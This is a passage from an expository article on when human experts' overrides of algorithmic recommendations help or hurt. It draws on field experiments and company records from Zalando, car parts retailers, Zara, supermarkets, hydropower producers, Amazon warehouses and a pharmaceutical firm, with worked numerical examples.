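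Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides did well, and they describe it as a sensible division of labour in which the algorithm stays within safe limits and experts go beyond them in selected cases. They did not test this explanation directly, but Zalando could do so by relaxing the guardrails for a random set of products without involving the managers. If profit rose by as much as it does with good overrides, the benefit would come from going beyond the guardrails, and the company could get it by changing them. If profit rose by less, the managers' knowledge of fashion would more likely explain why their overrides did well.

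The profit figures also leave out what happened after the experiments, which lasted about two weeks. Managers often propose discounts to clear stock that is selling badly, and a coat that stays on the shelf at €68 may need a larger discount in the spring. The figures may therefore overstate how profitable it is to block a discount.

### Keeping a product or changing its forecast

An earlier experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts also compared overrides with the software's decisions. The software flagged products that particular stores should stop carrying, and the company's merchants, who manage the product range, could choose to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

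Merchants' overrides increased profit on products whose sales were still growing and reduced it on mature and declining ones. Software that relies on past sales has little data on a new part, whereas a merchant may know how many cars will need it. The merchant's knowledge adds less when the part has ten years of sales history.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, also studied a car parts chain, but tested letting merchants adjust the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

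When a merchant corrects a forecast, the software can use the merchant's knowledge and still do the arithmetic of costs and margins. Schweitzer and Cachon had suggested the same division of work for newsvendor orders. The two car parts experiments are only weak evidence that this works better than overriding the decision, because neither compared the two. The first also covered only products that the software recommended dropping, while merchants in the second could affect a much wider set of decisions.

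An adjustment to a forecast can add as much error as it removes. If the algorithm's error is ε and the merchant changes the forecast by η, the new error is ε + η, and its variance is:

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise the merchant adds, and the third is negative if the merchant's changes tend to offset the algorithm's errors. So the adjustment reduces the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η).

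Suppose the algorithm's forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, with equal chances. A merchant who moves every forecast by 10 units in what they think is the right direction must be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. If they move it by only 5, they need to be right more than 62.5% of the time. A merchant who is right 70% of the time therefore has useful private information, but makes the forecasts worse on average by moving them 10 units and better by moving them 5.

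In the experiment, the merchants passed this test. Kesavan and colleagues report that their adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the algorithm's errors of −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. Overall, the adjustments reduced the variance of the errors by 1,768.

The average gain of 4.92% came mostly from a small part of the range. Kesavan and colleagues divided the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross margin. The top group produced 62% of the company's gross margin and 66% of the benefit from the merchants' adjustments, and the top two groups together produced 97% of the benefit. In three of the lower groups, merchants reduced profit. Limiting adjustments to the groups where they helped would have increased the total benefit by about a tenth. That estimate is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same results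 to identify those groups.

| Products | Forecast error without merchants | Forecast error with merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

These are average squared errors, adjusted for the number of stores. The merchants cut the error for growing products by more than half, although there were only 521 such products. They did not change the average error for established products, because better forecasts for higher-margin products offset worse forecasts for the rest. The worsening among lower-margin products is not statistically significant. One possible explanation for it is that two dozen merchants can't think carefully about 17,000 products and have more reason to try with the ones that earn the most. They nevertheless adjusted about four in five established products, at almost the same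 rate for high-margin and low-margin ones.

Forecast accuracy was also an imperfect guide to profit. The merchants' adjustments raised profit on products from large suppliers without a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. This is possible because some forecast errors cost more than others. If a part has a margin of €40 and costs €5 to keep in stock, a merchant who sets the forecast too high can lose less money than software that sets it slightly too low. A company that judged its merchants by forecast error alone could stop them from making profitable adjustments.

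### Choosing a trade-off instead of a price

Zalando has since moved its managers' judgement to a different place, at least during sales campaigns, which take up about 35% of the year. The old process combined the algorithm's discounts with manual changes and aimed at a target average discount. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a replacement that chooses the discount *d* for each product to maximise:

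long-term profit(*d*) + α × revenue(*d*)

Long-term profit includes an estimate of what unsold stock will earn later, so a deep discount today can reduce it if the stock could sell at a better price next month. The weight α is the most long-term profit the company is willing to give up for one more euro of revenue during the sale. At an α of 0.2, the software will deepen a discount as long as each extra euro of revenue costs less than 20 cents of long-term profit. The software calculates a full set of prices for each of several values of α, and managers compare the sets and choose one.

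A manager who wants to clear more stock can now raise α once, instead of cutting thousands of prices by hand, and the software will put the extra discounts where they cost the least. Under the old system, the manager could have ended up applying one discount across all countries.

In 23 randomised tests in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024, the new system earned about 6% more profit than the partly manual one (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 11%). Revenue and the number of items sold did not change significantly. Zalando had required only that the new system do no worse, since it also cut the time needed to set prices from hours to minutes.

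The 6% gain does not isolate the effect of human overrides, because the new system also forecasts demand by the day instead of by the week and pursues a different objective. Either difference could have produced the gain without any change in the managers' role. To isolate that role, Zalando would have to let managers adjust the new system's prices for a random set of products. The tests also provide little evidence about the choice of α, because the company did not compare managers' choices with a fixed value.

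### Which changes helped, and who paid

Human changes tended to add value where the algorithm had the least information or freedom to act. The car parts merchants did best with growing products, and Zalando's managers may have done best where guardrails restricted the algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises an experiment on loan applications by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. The gain was larger when people overruled the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output.

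However, people don't always override where it helps. In a talk titled *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, Liang Xu described a field experiment with store managers who received automatic recommendations on when and how much to reorder. The managers delayed recommended orders, placed orders when the system recommended none, and inflated quantities. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was accurate and followed them more when it was inaccurate, which Xu calls a "compliance trap". This is probably because managers feel able to rely on themselves when demand is steady and easy for the software to forecast, but want help when demand is erratic and the algorithm is least accurate.

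A manager in this trap might have excellent private information about erratic products and never use it. The company could easily take high adherence on those products as a sign that the recommendations were good. Limiting all overrides would reduce the unhelpful changes to steady products but would not encourage the useful changes to erratic ones. Telling managers how accurate the algorithm has been for each product might do both, although Xu's experiment did not test this.

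The experiments mostly measure costs and benefits to the company, though other people are often affected too. Alibaba's original algorithm saved cardboard but left packers with the fiddly work of fitting everything in. When a packer switched to a larger box, the job became easier and the company paid for the extra cardboard. The new algorithm uses some extra cardboard to speed up packing, and Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year. But workers would benefit only if the instructions became easier to follow and Alibaba did not simply expect more packages per hour.

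At Zalando, bad overrides cost the company money but gave customers cheaper clothes. Blocking the overrides raised the prices of the affected products by about 15% in the second experiment, and blocking the better half of the overrides left both the company and its customers worse off.

Decision-makers may themselves lose out when a recommendation is bad. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (2023) studied a ride-hailing platform that recommended places for drivers to wait. Drivers were less likely to go if the advice contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or if other drivers were doing something else. A driver who follows the advice and finds no passengers loses their own time and fuel. Sending many drivers to one area may also shorten customers' waits but leave each driver with fewer fares, so ignoring the advice can be the right decision for the driver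 even if it lowers the platform's profit.

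## Company records of overrides

Zalando and the car parts retailers could measure the value of overrides because they blocked or allowed some of them at random. A company without such an experiment can still record each recommendation alongside what its employees did. Researchers have used such records from a fashion chain, supermarkets and a hydropower producer. It is fairly easy to find out from them when people override, but much harder to tell whether an override helped.

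### Zara's old rule and its new software

Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, ends each season with a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country, supported by a small committee, decides how far to cut each price, usually once a week. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes how managers did this before they had software. A weekly report gave them the sales and stock of each price category, a set of similar products on sale at the same price. It also gave the category's "rotation", the number of weeks the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales.

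Managers usually cut a price when the stock would last beyond the end of the sale or when they wanted to merge two categories. Under Zara's rules, categories that reach the same price must stay together, so a manager who cuts the €19.95 tops to match the €14.95 ones has one fewer price to set for the rest of the sale.

Neither habit maximises revenue. Suppose six weeks remain and a country has 100 coats of one kind, which sell at 12 a week when priced at €40. The stock would last more than eight weeks, so the old rule would lead to a price cut. Cutting the price to €25 would sell all 100 coats and bring in €2,500, while keeping it at €40 would sell only 72 but bring in €2,880.

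The new software forecast demand and searched for the prices that would raise the most revenue over the rest of the sale, within Zara's pricing rules. If a manager entered a different price, the screen showed a new revenue forecast. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without pressure. Managers in countries where Zara owned the shops had to use the software but could override its prices. Franchises, separate firms that run Zara's shops in some countries, could ignore it.

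When Zara rolled the software out in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. In that winter's sale, which covered 56 countries, managers of Zara's own stores followed 61.0% of them and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers commonly cut prices that the software had recommended leaving alone. At least half of its recommendations were for no cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

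Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this partly to status quo bias, a preference for the existing way of deciding. If they are right, overrides should be most common where the old rule and the software disagree, namely on slow-selling products and on groups with many prices to merge.

### When managers overrode the prices

Zara's records covered 20 groups of women's clothing in seven sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013, and contained 374,366 pricing decisions. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used only data from the first sale in their main analysis, because Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen.

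They analysed it with a Heckman regression, which has two stages:

- probability of an override = Φ(*γ* · *x*)
- size of the override = *β* · *x* + *λ* × correction

Here *x* describes the decision by the week in which the stock would run out at the current rate of sales, the number of price categories in the group, and the week, product group and country. The method estimates the weights *γ* and *β* from the data, and Φ turns a weighted sum into a probability using the normal distribution. The size of an override is the gap between the price charged and the recommended price, as a percentage of the recommended price, so charging €15 instead of €20 is an override of 25%.

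The second stage needs a correction because it uses only the prices of managers who disagreed with the recommendation strongly enough to override it. The others may have changed their minds on seeing the recommendation or had the same price in mind all along, so nobody knows what they would have charged without it. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether managers override but not how far they go. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had no such variable, so their correction relies on the exact shape of the normal distribution. The first stage doesn't need the correction, so its results are more reliable.

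| Winter 2010 sale | Own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations overridden | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Average size of override, counting adherence as zero | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Each extra week to clear the stock: probability of override | +0.91 points | +0.98 points |
| Each extra week to clear the stock: size of override | +1.25 points | +0.90 points |
| Each extra price category: probability of override | +2.64 points | −1.50 points |
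| Each extra price category: size of override | +2.62 points | no significant change |

In own-store countries, each extra week needed to clear the stock went with a 0.91 percentage point higher probability of an override, a 2.3% increase on the base of 39.0%. Stock can differ by many weeks, and a category that would sell out ten weeks later than another would be about nine percentage points more likely to have an override.

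Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this result to stock being visible and prominent on the screen, whereas revenue was an abstract forecast. But the managers may also have had good reason to doubt the software. If a coat is selling slowly because the winter is mild, a manager may expect demand to stay weak when the software forecasts a recovery. Zara could have tested the two explanations by hiding the run-out time for a random half of the categories. If managers still overrode the software more often for slow sellers in those categories, the prominence of the figure would not be the cause.

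When there were more prices to set, own-store managers overrode the software more, as they would if they were still merging categories to reduce their work. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less, as if they were leaving the extra work to the software. One possible reason for the difference is that own-store managers set prices alongside one another at Zara's headquarters in Spain and may have felt that they had to prove themselves, while franchise managers worked separately. The records cannot be used to test this explanation.

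The franchise result may also have a simpler cause. Managers who override by merging categories early in the sale have few categories left later, so if they keep overriding, few categories will go with many overrides even if workload has no effect. When franchise managers did override, they typically ended up with one category fewer than the software recommended, so they had not abandoned the old habit.

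### Adding a figure to compare with

Zara then changed the screen twice. From summer 2011 it showed managers the measure the software was maximising, clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. A manager who had earned €42,000 from stock worth €100,000 at full price would see 42. From summer 2012 the screen also showed the manager's own figure for the same product group in the same week a year earlier.

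Every country got each change at the same time, so there was no unchanged group for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca instead used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in adherence among franchises with the change among own stores. If adherence had risen from 46% to 58% among franchises and from 61% to 63.5% among own stores, the estimate would be 12 − 2.5, or 9.5 percentage points.

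The revenue figure alone had no statistically significant effect. After Zara added the previous year's figure, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to own stores, from a starting level of 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers could not interpret the revenue figure until they had something to compare it with. They argue that the change did more than remind franchises to use the software, because showing revenue alone would also have reminded them. But some managers may have treated the previous year's figure as a target and tried harder to beat it, without understanding revenue any better.

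The company's own stores are an awkward comparison group. Their managers had asked for the changes and saw them too, so if the changes raised their adherence, the 9.5 points are an underestimate. But adherence started much lower at the franchises and might have caught up anyway, which would make the estimate too high.

Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchises that had followed the fewest recommendations and by 5.5 points in the next-lowest quarter. It did not change in the third and fell by 4.7 points in the top quarter. Some of this would have happened without any change to the screen, because a manager with unusually low adherence in one sale tends to be closer to the average in the next. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the two changes preliminary. Average adherence was still below 70% after the changes.

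### Whether the overrides cost Zara money

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, a summary for managers, reports that managers who deviated more often from the recommendations achieved less revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also found that adherence and the revenue measure were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010.

Both patterns could appear even if overrides had no effect on revenue. In a country with a mild winter, coats sell slowly and their stock lasts longer. Slow sales reduce revenue and, as the regression found, lead managers to override more. Comparing that country with a colder one would make overrides appear to reduce revenue. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the software's prices beat the old ones, although it doesn't show which overrides reduced revenue. Managers sometimes know about a local trend or a special day, and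 Zara's records don't show when they did.

Override rates do not show whether overriding improves decisions. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of recommendations about which parts to stock, and made the right decision in 53% of all cases. Their overrides helped only if following every recommendation would have been right less than 53% of the time.

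### Supermarket managers who ordered early

Sometimes a pattern in the overrides reveals a cost that the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) compared automatic order proposals with actual orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quiet ones.

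Suppose the software schedules ten cases of soup for delivery on Friday, and the manager moves four of them to Tuesday. If keeping a case in stock costs €0.10 a day, holding four cases for three extra days costs €1.20, so the override is a mistake by the software's objective. But if shelving a case costs €0.70 more in staff time on a crowded Friday, the override saves €2.80 in staff time and the shop gains €1.60 overall.

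Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers probably improved on the system by allowing for the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from having more products on the shelf, both of which the system left out. They inferred this from which products' orders the managers moved. The changes depended on features such as case size relative to average demand, shelf space and the uncertainty of demand. Managers who simply distrusted the software would have had less reason to vary their changes in this way.

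It is unclear from this inference who benefits from the overrides. The chain gains from easier Fridays only if it can pay for fewer hours or serve customers better. Otherwise, the manager has spent €1.20 of the chain's money on a more comfortable day. Van Donselaar and colleagues list this possibility among the reasons for overriding, since a store manager's incentives may differ from the system's aim of minimising costs.

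They then built a method that learns from the managers' changes to adjust the automatic proposals. It uses an old idea in operations management: managers' decisions are sensible on average but inconsistent, so a rule fitted to their past decisions can do better than they do. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average level of stock. Alibaba's later box-packing algorithm also learned from overrides. Both methods can copy bad habits along with good ones.

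### Orders cut after a shelf runs empty

Özdemir and Tenhiälä, in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, found a bad ordering habit at an upmarket European chain. They analysed 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals in three stores. Staff cut the software's proposed order in 21% of cases if the product had run out in the previous week, and in 15% if it had not. One might expect fewer cuts after a stockout, since an empty shelf is a reason to order more.

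Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to censorship bias, which means treating sales as if they were demand after a stockout. Suppose a shop sells 40 ready meals and runs out at three in the afternoon. The software allows for the customers who came later and recommends ordering 60. An employee who sees sales of 40 thinks 60 is too many and orders 45.

Other influences explain part of the six-point gap. After allowing for them, a recent stockout raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6% that also counts days when the software proposed nothing. Staff were also more likely to cut proposals that were large compared with their recent orders, and this effect was stronger. The two effects are easy to confuse, because the software may propose more than usual after a stockout.

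Staff chose which orders to cut, so Özdemir and Tenhiälä could not simply compare how often items ran out after cut and uncut orders. They jointly estimated the decision to cut and the risk of running out, using factors that should influence only the decision, such as an item's size or a hot day ahead. The method depends on that assumption, which is doubtful for hot days because heat may well change how many people buy ready meals.

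They estimated that a product would run out again 37% of the time if staff cut its order after a recent stockout, compared with 15% for cuts at other times. In their model, most of this difference arises because a product that has just run out is considerably more likely to do so again even if nobody changes its order, not because of the bias. Cutting an order raises the risk at any time, but only somewhat more after a recent stockout.

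The finding suggests a middle way between allowing all overrides and banning them. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma in restocking vending machines, where allowing all overrides can let in bias and noise, while banning them may waste private information. Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated three rules for blocking cuts, using records from two other stores where staff had made 842 cuts. The product ran out after 154 of them.

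| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Number followed by a stockout | Change in profit | Change in inventory costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit per unit was about four times the inventory cost, so a 1% rise in profit is worth roughly four times as much as a 1% rise in costs. On that basis, the third rule gains about four times what it costs and the second about one and a half times, while the first loses money although it would have caught most of the stockouts. Even the third rule would have blocked 77 cuts that did no visible harm. The gains depend on the researchers' forecasts of what customers would have bought if the product had been in stock, which nobody can observe. Some shoppers may also buy a similar product instead,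 which would make the gains smaller.

Empty shelves are still a better measure than the gap between an order and the software's proposal, because they show what happened in the shop. They would also reveal the software's error if staff had followed a proposal that was too small.

### Asking hydropower planners for their reasons

A hydropower producer decides hour by hour how much water to send through its turbines. Electricity prices change during the day, and water released now can't be saved for a better price in the evening. Water from one plant can take hours to reach the next one downstream, and environmental rules restrict the producer's choices. These interactions are hard to keep track of, so producers use optimisation models to draft the plan, which planners then change.

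Käki, Kemppainen and Liesiö (2019), in *What to Do When Decision-Makers Deviate from Model Recommendations?*, compared the recommendations of one producer's optimisation tool with the planners' actual decisions, and asked the planners about the differences in a daily web survey. Some of the changes made money, but most made the plan worse.

*Value of human intervention in model-driven hydroelectricity production planning* (Rantakallio, 2016), a master's thesis, reports a case study of a producer whose planners adjusted more than 80% of the model's hourly recommendations, by nearly 20% on average. Their plans had rounder numbers and fewer changes from hour to hour than the model's. They often intervened because the model's plan would have required too many adjustments by the control room or unnecessary generator starts. Planned maintenance also led to large changes.

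Overall, the planners and the model achieved similar prices for the electricity. Planners achieved a slightly higher price than the model when they intervened only because of their view of the market, and a lower one when outside factors such as maintenance played a part.

The lower price is weak evidence of poor judgement, however. If a generator is out of service when prices peak, the planner cannot follow the model's plan and has to sell the power at another time for less. The achieved price also leaves out the cost of starting a generator. Suppose starting one for a single high-priced hour would earn €200 more but cause €300 of wear. A planner who skips the start lowers the achieved price but saves the company €100.

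As in the printer factory, no feasible override can beat the optimiser's plan if the researcher scores both using the optimiser's own objective and price forecasts. Scoring with actual prices, known a day later, is a fairer test of a planner's view of the market, but it leaves out wear on the machines and the workload in the control room.

Asking for reasons records some of the private information missing from a list of numbers, and a daily survey reaches people while they still remember the decision. People may still give respectable reasons for changes they make out of habit, such as a preference for round numbers. A company can check some answers against other records, such as the maintenance schedule. Käki and colleagues concluded that combining the financial comparison with the planners' own comments was the better way to find out what needed correcting. Zara had hundreds of prices per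 manager per week, so it could have asked about one override in fifty but not about all of them.

### Changing the inputs instead of the plan

Käki and colleagues proposed that planners stop editing the plan and instead change the model's inputs so that it produces a new one.

In the printer factory, the manager learns that customers will take only 18 colour printers. If the manager edits the plan, lowering 20 to 18, they must also decide how to use the two free places on the tray machine. If they forget, the factory makes 18 colour and 15 black-and-white printers and earns $4,650, the same as if they had ignored the sales office. If the manager instead edits the inputs, lowering the limit on colour printers from 20 to 18, the software solves the model again and returns a plan for 18 colour and 17 black-and-white printers, which earns $4,790.

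Few managers would need help choosing black-and-white printers to fill two places. On a river with several hydropower plants, a planner who manually reduces the flow at one has to work out how this will affect every plant downstream hours later. It is easier to enter a generator outage from five until seven and let the software calculate the rest.

The new solution also shows that the limit lowers profit from $5,050 to $4,790, or by $130 for each colour printer that customers won't take. So it would be worth offering a discount of up to $130 to sell a nineteenth, as long as the other 18 customers still pay the full price. A manager who edits the plan without solving the model again might never see the $130 figure.

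Changing a model's inputs also leaves a more useful record than changing its output. If the log shows a limit of 18 on colour sales, the company can check that limit against what customers bought, whereas "18 instead of 20" doesn't explain the override. If the limit was right, the model developer can arrange for the sales office's figures to enter the model automatically.

But the software will optimise for whatever limit a manager enters, even a mistaken one. If there is a 50% chance that only 18 will sell, the original plan of 20 and 15 is still better by $60 a day on average. A manager who enters 18 as a firm limit gets the worse plan. To avoid this, the software would have to accept a probability, and managers would have to estimate it reasonably well. Someone who wants to make 18 colour printers for other reasons can also enter a false limit, although repeated false limits would show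 up in the sales figures.

Planners sometimes override a model because it leaves something out, which they can't fix by changing an input. If the hydropower model has no cost for starting a generator, for example, a model developer has to add it to the objective. Rantakallio recommended building the feasibility problems and regular maintenance into the model. This would give planners more time to judge the market, where their changes had done slightly better than the model.

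The closest test of the idea is the car parts experiment, in which merchants who could adjust the demand forecast did better than full automation. A hydropower producer could test it more directly by letting planners edit the plan on some randomly chosen days and only the inputs on others. The comparison should include generator wear and control room work as well as the price of the electricity. Otherwise the input-only days could look better only because planners could not prevent the extra starts.

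## Reports from organisations where an optimised plan met resistance

The hydropower planners and Zara's managers were allowed to change the software's recommendations. In some organisations that permission is disputed, because managers and their superiors disagree about who should decide, or because a plan affects people who never agreed to it. Journalists, and researchers who worked with the organisations, have described several such cases.

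### Staffing software at Amazon

In June 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal documents, that Amazon was testing software that moves warehouse workers between jobs as package volumes change, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The tool, called Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. Amazon's planners projected that it would save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

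At that pace the software recalculates 200 times in a ten-hour shift. No manager can weigh each result, so managers probably decide whether to follow the software in general.

A second Business Insider report, in July, drew on planning documents and messages from Amazon's internal chat. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology news site, managers ignored recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automation, and found ways around it. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which limits managers' freedom to override the software, one manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

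BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the overrides to distrust, but many of the complaints describe specific faults. Managers wrote that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in volume, pulled workers out of urgent areas, and caused packages to circle the building instead of going through the first time. If a dip lasts ten minutes and another area is a five-minute walk away, a worker sent there and back spends the whole dip walking.

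Another manager asked whether the software knew that Henry, who was six foot three, was far better at a certain job than Henrietta, who was 67 and under five feet tall. This private information may well be accurate, but Amazon would still have good reason to leave it out of the model, because software that assigned work by age and body size could discriminate unlawfully.

Other overrides had more to do with incentives. Some managers wanted to keep extra workers to protect their own area's productivity. Suppose three people in receiving can unload 60 boxes an hour, or pack 150 parcels an hour if they move to packing on a busy afternoon. The move helps the building but worsens the receiving manager's figures. A manager judged only on receiving has reason to refuse, even if they trust the software completely. Explaining the algorithm better wouldn't change that, but judging managers on the whole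 building's results might.

Amazon's planners also noted that some sites were overstaffed and that some managers hid hours by editing time records. Hiding hours could make the recommendations worse. If ten people packed 1,000 parcels in an hour but the records showed only eight people, software using those records would calculate 125 parcels per person instead of 100. It would then recommend eight people the next time 1,000 parcels arrived, leaving the manager short of staff and with another reason to hide hours.

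### Measuring accuracy while managers override

The planners concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." According to IT之家, the planners argued, among other things, that Amazon could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement.

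The argument is basically sound. If the software recommends 20 packers, the manager keeps 24 and every parcel leaves on time, nobody learns whether 20 would have been enough. Looking only at the hours when managers followed the software doesn't solve this, because managers choose those hours. Suppose the software's staffing is right in 80 hours out of 100, and managers override it in 15 of the 20 hours when it is wrong and in 5 of the 80 when it is right. It will then be right in 75 of the 80 hours when they follow it, or 94%, although it is right only 80% of the time overall.

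| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager follows | 75 hours | 5 hours |
| Manager overrides | 5 hours | 15 hours |

The software was right in 75 of the 80 hours when managers followed it, or 94%, but its true accuracy is 80%. If managers instead overrode it mostly when it was right, the same calculation would understate its accuracy. The doctor who learns whether a machine was right only when a biopsy follows has a similar problem.

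Amazon could solve the problem by enforcing the recommendations in a random selection of hours and leaving managers free in the rest, much as Zalando blocked a random selection of price cuts. Enforcing them in every hour would show how the software's staffing performs, but Amazon could no longer compare it with the managers' staffing to find out whether their overrides had been useful. Amazon can check part of the system's accuracy without enforcing anything. According to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the system forecasts package volumes, and Amazon can compare a forecast of 6,000 packages with the number that arrived, however many people were on the floor.

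One of the planners' measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing. Enforcing the plan would meet that target automatically, even if parcels left later than before. The planners also treated the overrides as proof that advice doesn't change behaviour, rather than as a sign of the software's limits. Their evidence fits both readings, and they can't tell which is right without knowing which overrides helped.

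Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July story was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, and that the software only gave managers better information and left the final staffing decisions to them. It also said that the quoted passages came from an early planning document, that the chat channel contained only a few managers and existed to collect criticism, and that the problems were neither widespread nor continuing. Amazon's account can be true alongside the planners' hopes, since a company can leave decisions with managers during a pilot and intend to restrict them later. Neither Amazon nor Business Insider has published how often managers overrode the recommendations, or what happened to delivery times and labour costs when they did.

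Shopifreaks remarks that it is hard to get managers to let software decide while holding them accountable for the decisions. If the software assigns four too few people to packing and the parcels go out late, a manager who could not override it can fairly object to being blamed. A company that enforces recommendations would have to hold someone else responsible, such as the team that runs the software.

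### Eighteen years of discretion

A pharmaceutical company let its managers keep the freedom that Amazon's planners wanted to restrict. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin studied the UK subsidiary of an American firm that sells medicines for people and animals. The company bought a forecasting support system in about 1997 and used it until 2015. The software predicts demand from past sales and lets people change the prediction.

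Before the purchase, staff had often forecast by laying a ruler across paper sales graphs. A group of middle managers chose the new system over two alternatives by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. The marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts, which let them bypass the statistical methods whose accuracy was the supplier's selling point.

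The managers told the researchers that they used the system extensively, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding it. They could type in a different number, or they could change the statistical method's settings or the length of sales history it used until it gave a forecast they liked. The second kind of override can look like a statistical forecast, so a company that counted only the typed changes would overestimate adherence.

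Some of the changes made sense because the software could only extend straight-line trends, whereas a new drug typically sells slowly at first, then steadily, and then loses sales to cheaper copies when its patent expires. If sales ran at 100, 120 and 140 and the patent then expired, the software would forecast 160 just as demand began to fall.

When Fildes and Goodwin compared more than 3,000 forecasts with actual demand, they found that managers' adjustments often reduced accuracy. The process encouraged mistakes. A logistics manager was supposed to produce a baseline from past sales alone, which a review meeting would then adjust for market intelligence, such as news of a competitor. But managers sometimes used market intelligence in the baseline, and people at the meeting sometimes justified changes by pointing to recent sales, so the same information could affect a forecast twice.

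The meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time a month for around 350 products, or nearly 14 minutes per product. Managers knew this was a burden. Two of them had qualifications in Six Sigma, a statistical method for reducing defects, and the company had made forecasting one of its Six Sigma projects. But none of the logistics managers had training in statistical forecasting, and the company had long since lost the software's manual. In the meetings the researchers attended, nobody suggested changing the system or the basic process.

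Fildes and Goodwin explain this partly by what each person gained. People who adjust a forecast feel that they are using their expertise, and the software makes the result look scientific. Fildes and Goodwin also draw on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that examines people and technologies as parts of one network. According to this theory, designers build a preferred way of working into a product, and the preference is weak if users can easily get around it. The forecasting system's design only weakly favoured its own statistical forecasts. Everyone could use the system as they liked, so no one had a reason to object, and Fildes and Goodwin propose that such an arrangement lasts until some outside force disturbs it.

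The history fits this explanation. The Six Sigma project was under way when the first visits began in 2004, and the old system stayed in use for another decade. The practice ended when changes at the company led it to adopt new software, which brought a revised forecasting process. However, a company that replaces its software usually changes other things too, such as staff and reporting lines, so the timing does not prove that the new software ended the practice.

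An easier remedy might have been to save the software's original forecast and compare both versions with demand each month. Few companies do this. In an earlier survey by Fildes and Goodwin, only 44% of forecasters claimed to check whether their changes improved accuracy. The pharmaceutical company's managers believed that the system had made forecasts more accurate, but no data existed to support this belief.

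Fildes and Goodwin argue that a system people accept but use badly may be better than one that imposes the best answer and is rejected. Rejection can happen quickly, as when a manager at Amazon had enforcement suspended. But a company that settles for acceptance can lose a lot of managers' time over the years. At 80 hours a month, the subsidiary's managers would have spent more than 10,000 hours in forecasting meetings between 2004 and 2015.

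### Re-optimising around experts' edits

Some companies try to keep both the software's arithmetic and the experts' freedom. Wang and Turiel (2026), in *Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design*, describe how the software company Databricks decides which salesperson looks after which customer. The choices affect each other, because every account uses up part of a salesperson's time. An optimisation model drafts a plan, field leaders edit it, and the software then solves the problem again with their edits taken into account. Leaving out some penalties, the model maximises:

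α × account value + β × continuity + γ × edits kept

Account value is a score for how promising a customer is. Continuity is the benefit of keeping a customer with the same salesperson. The third term favours plans that preserve changes leaders made earlier in the planning round.

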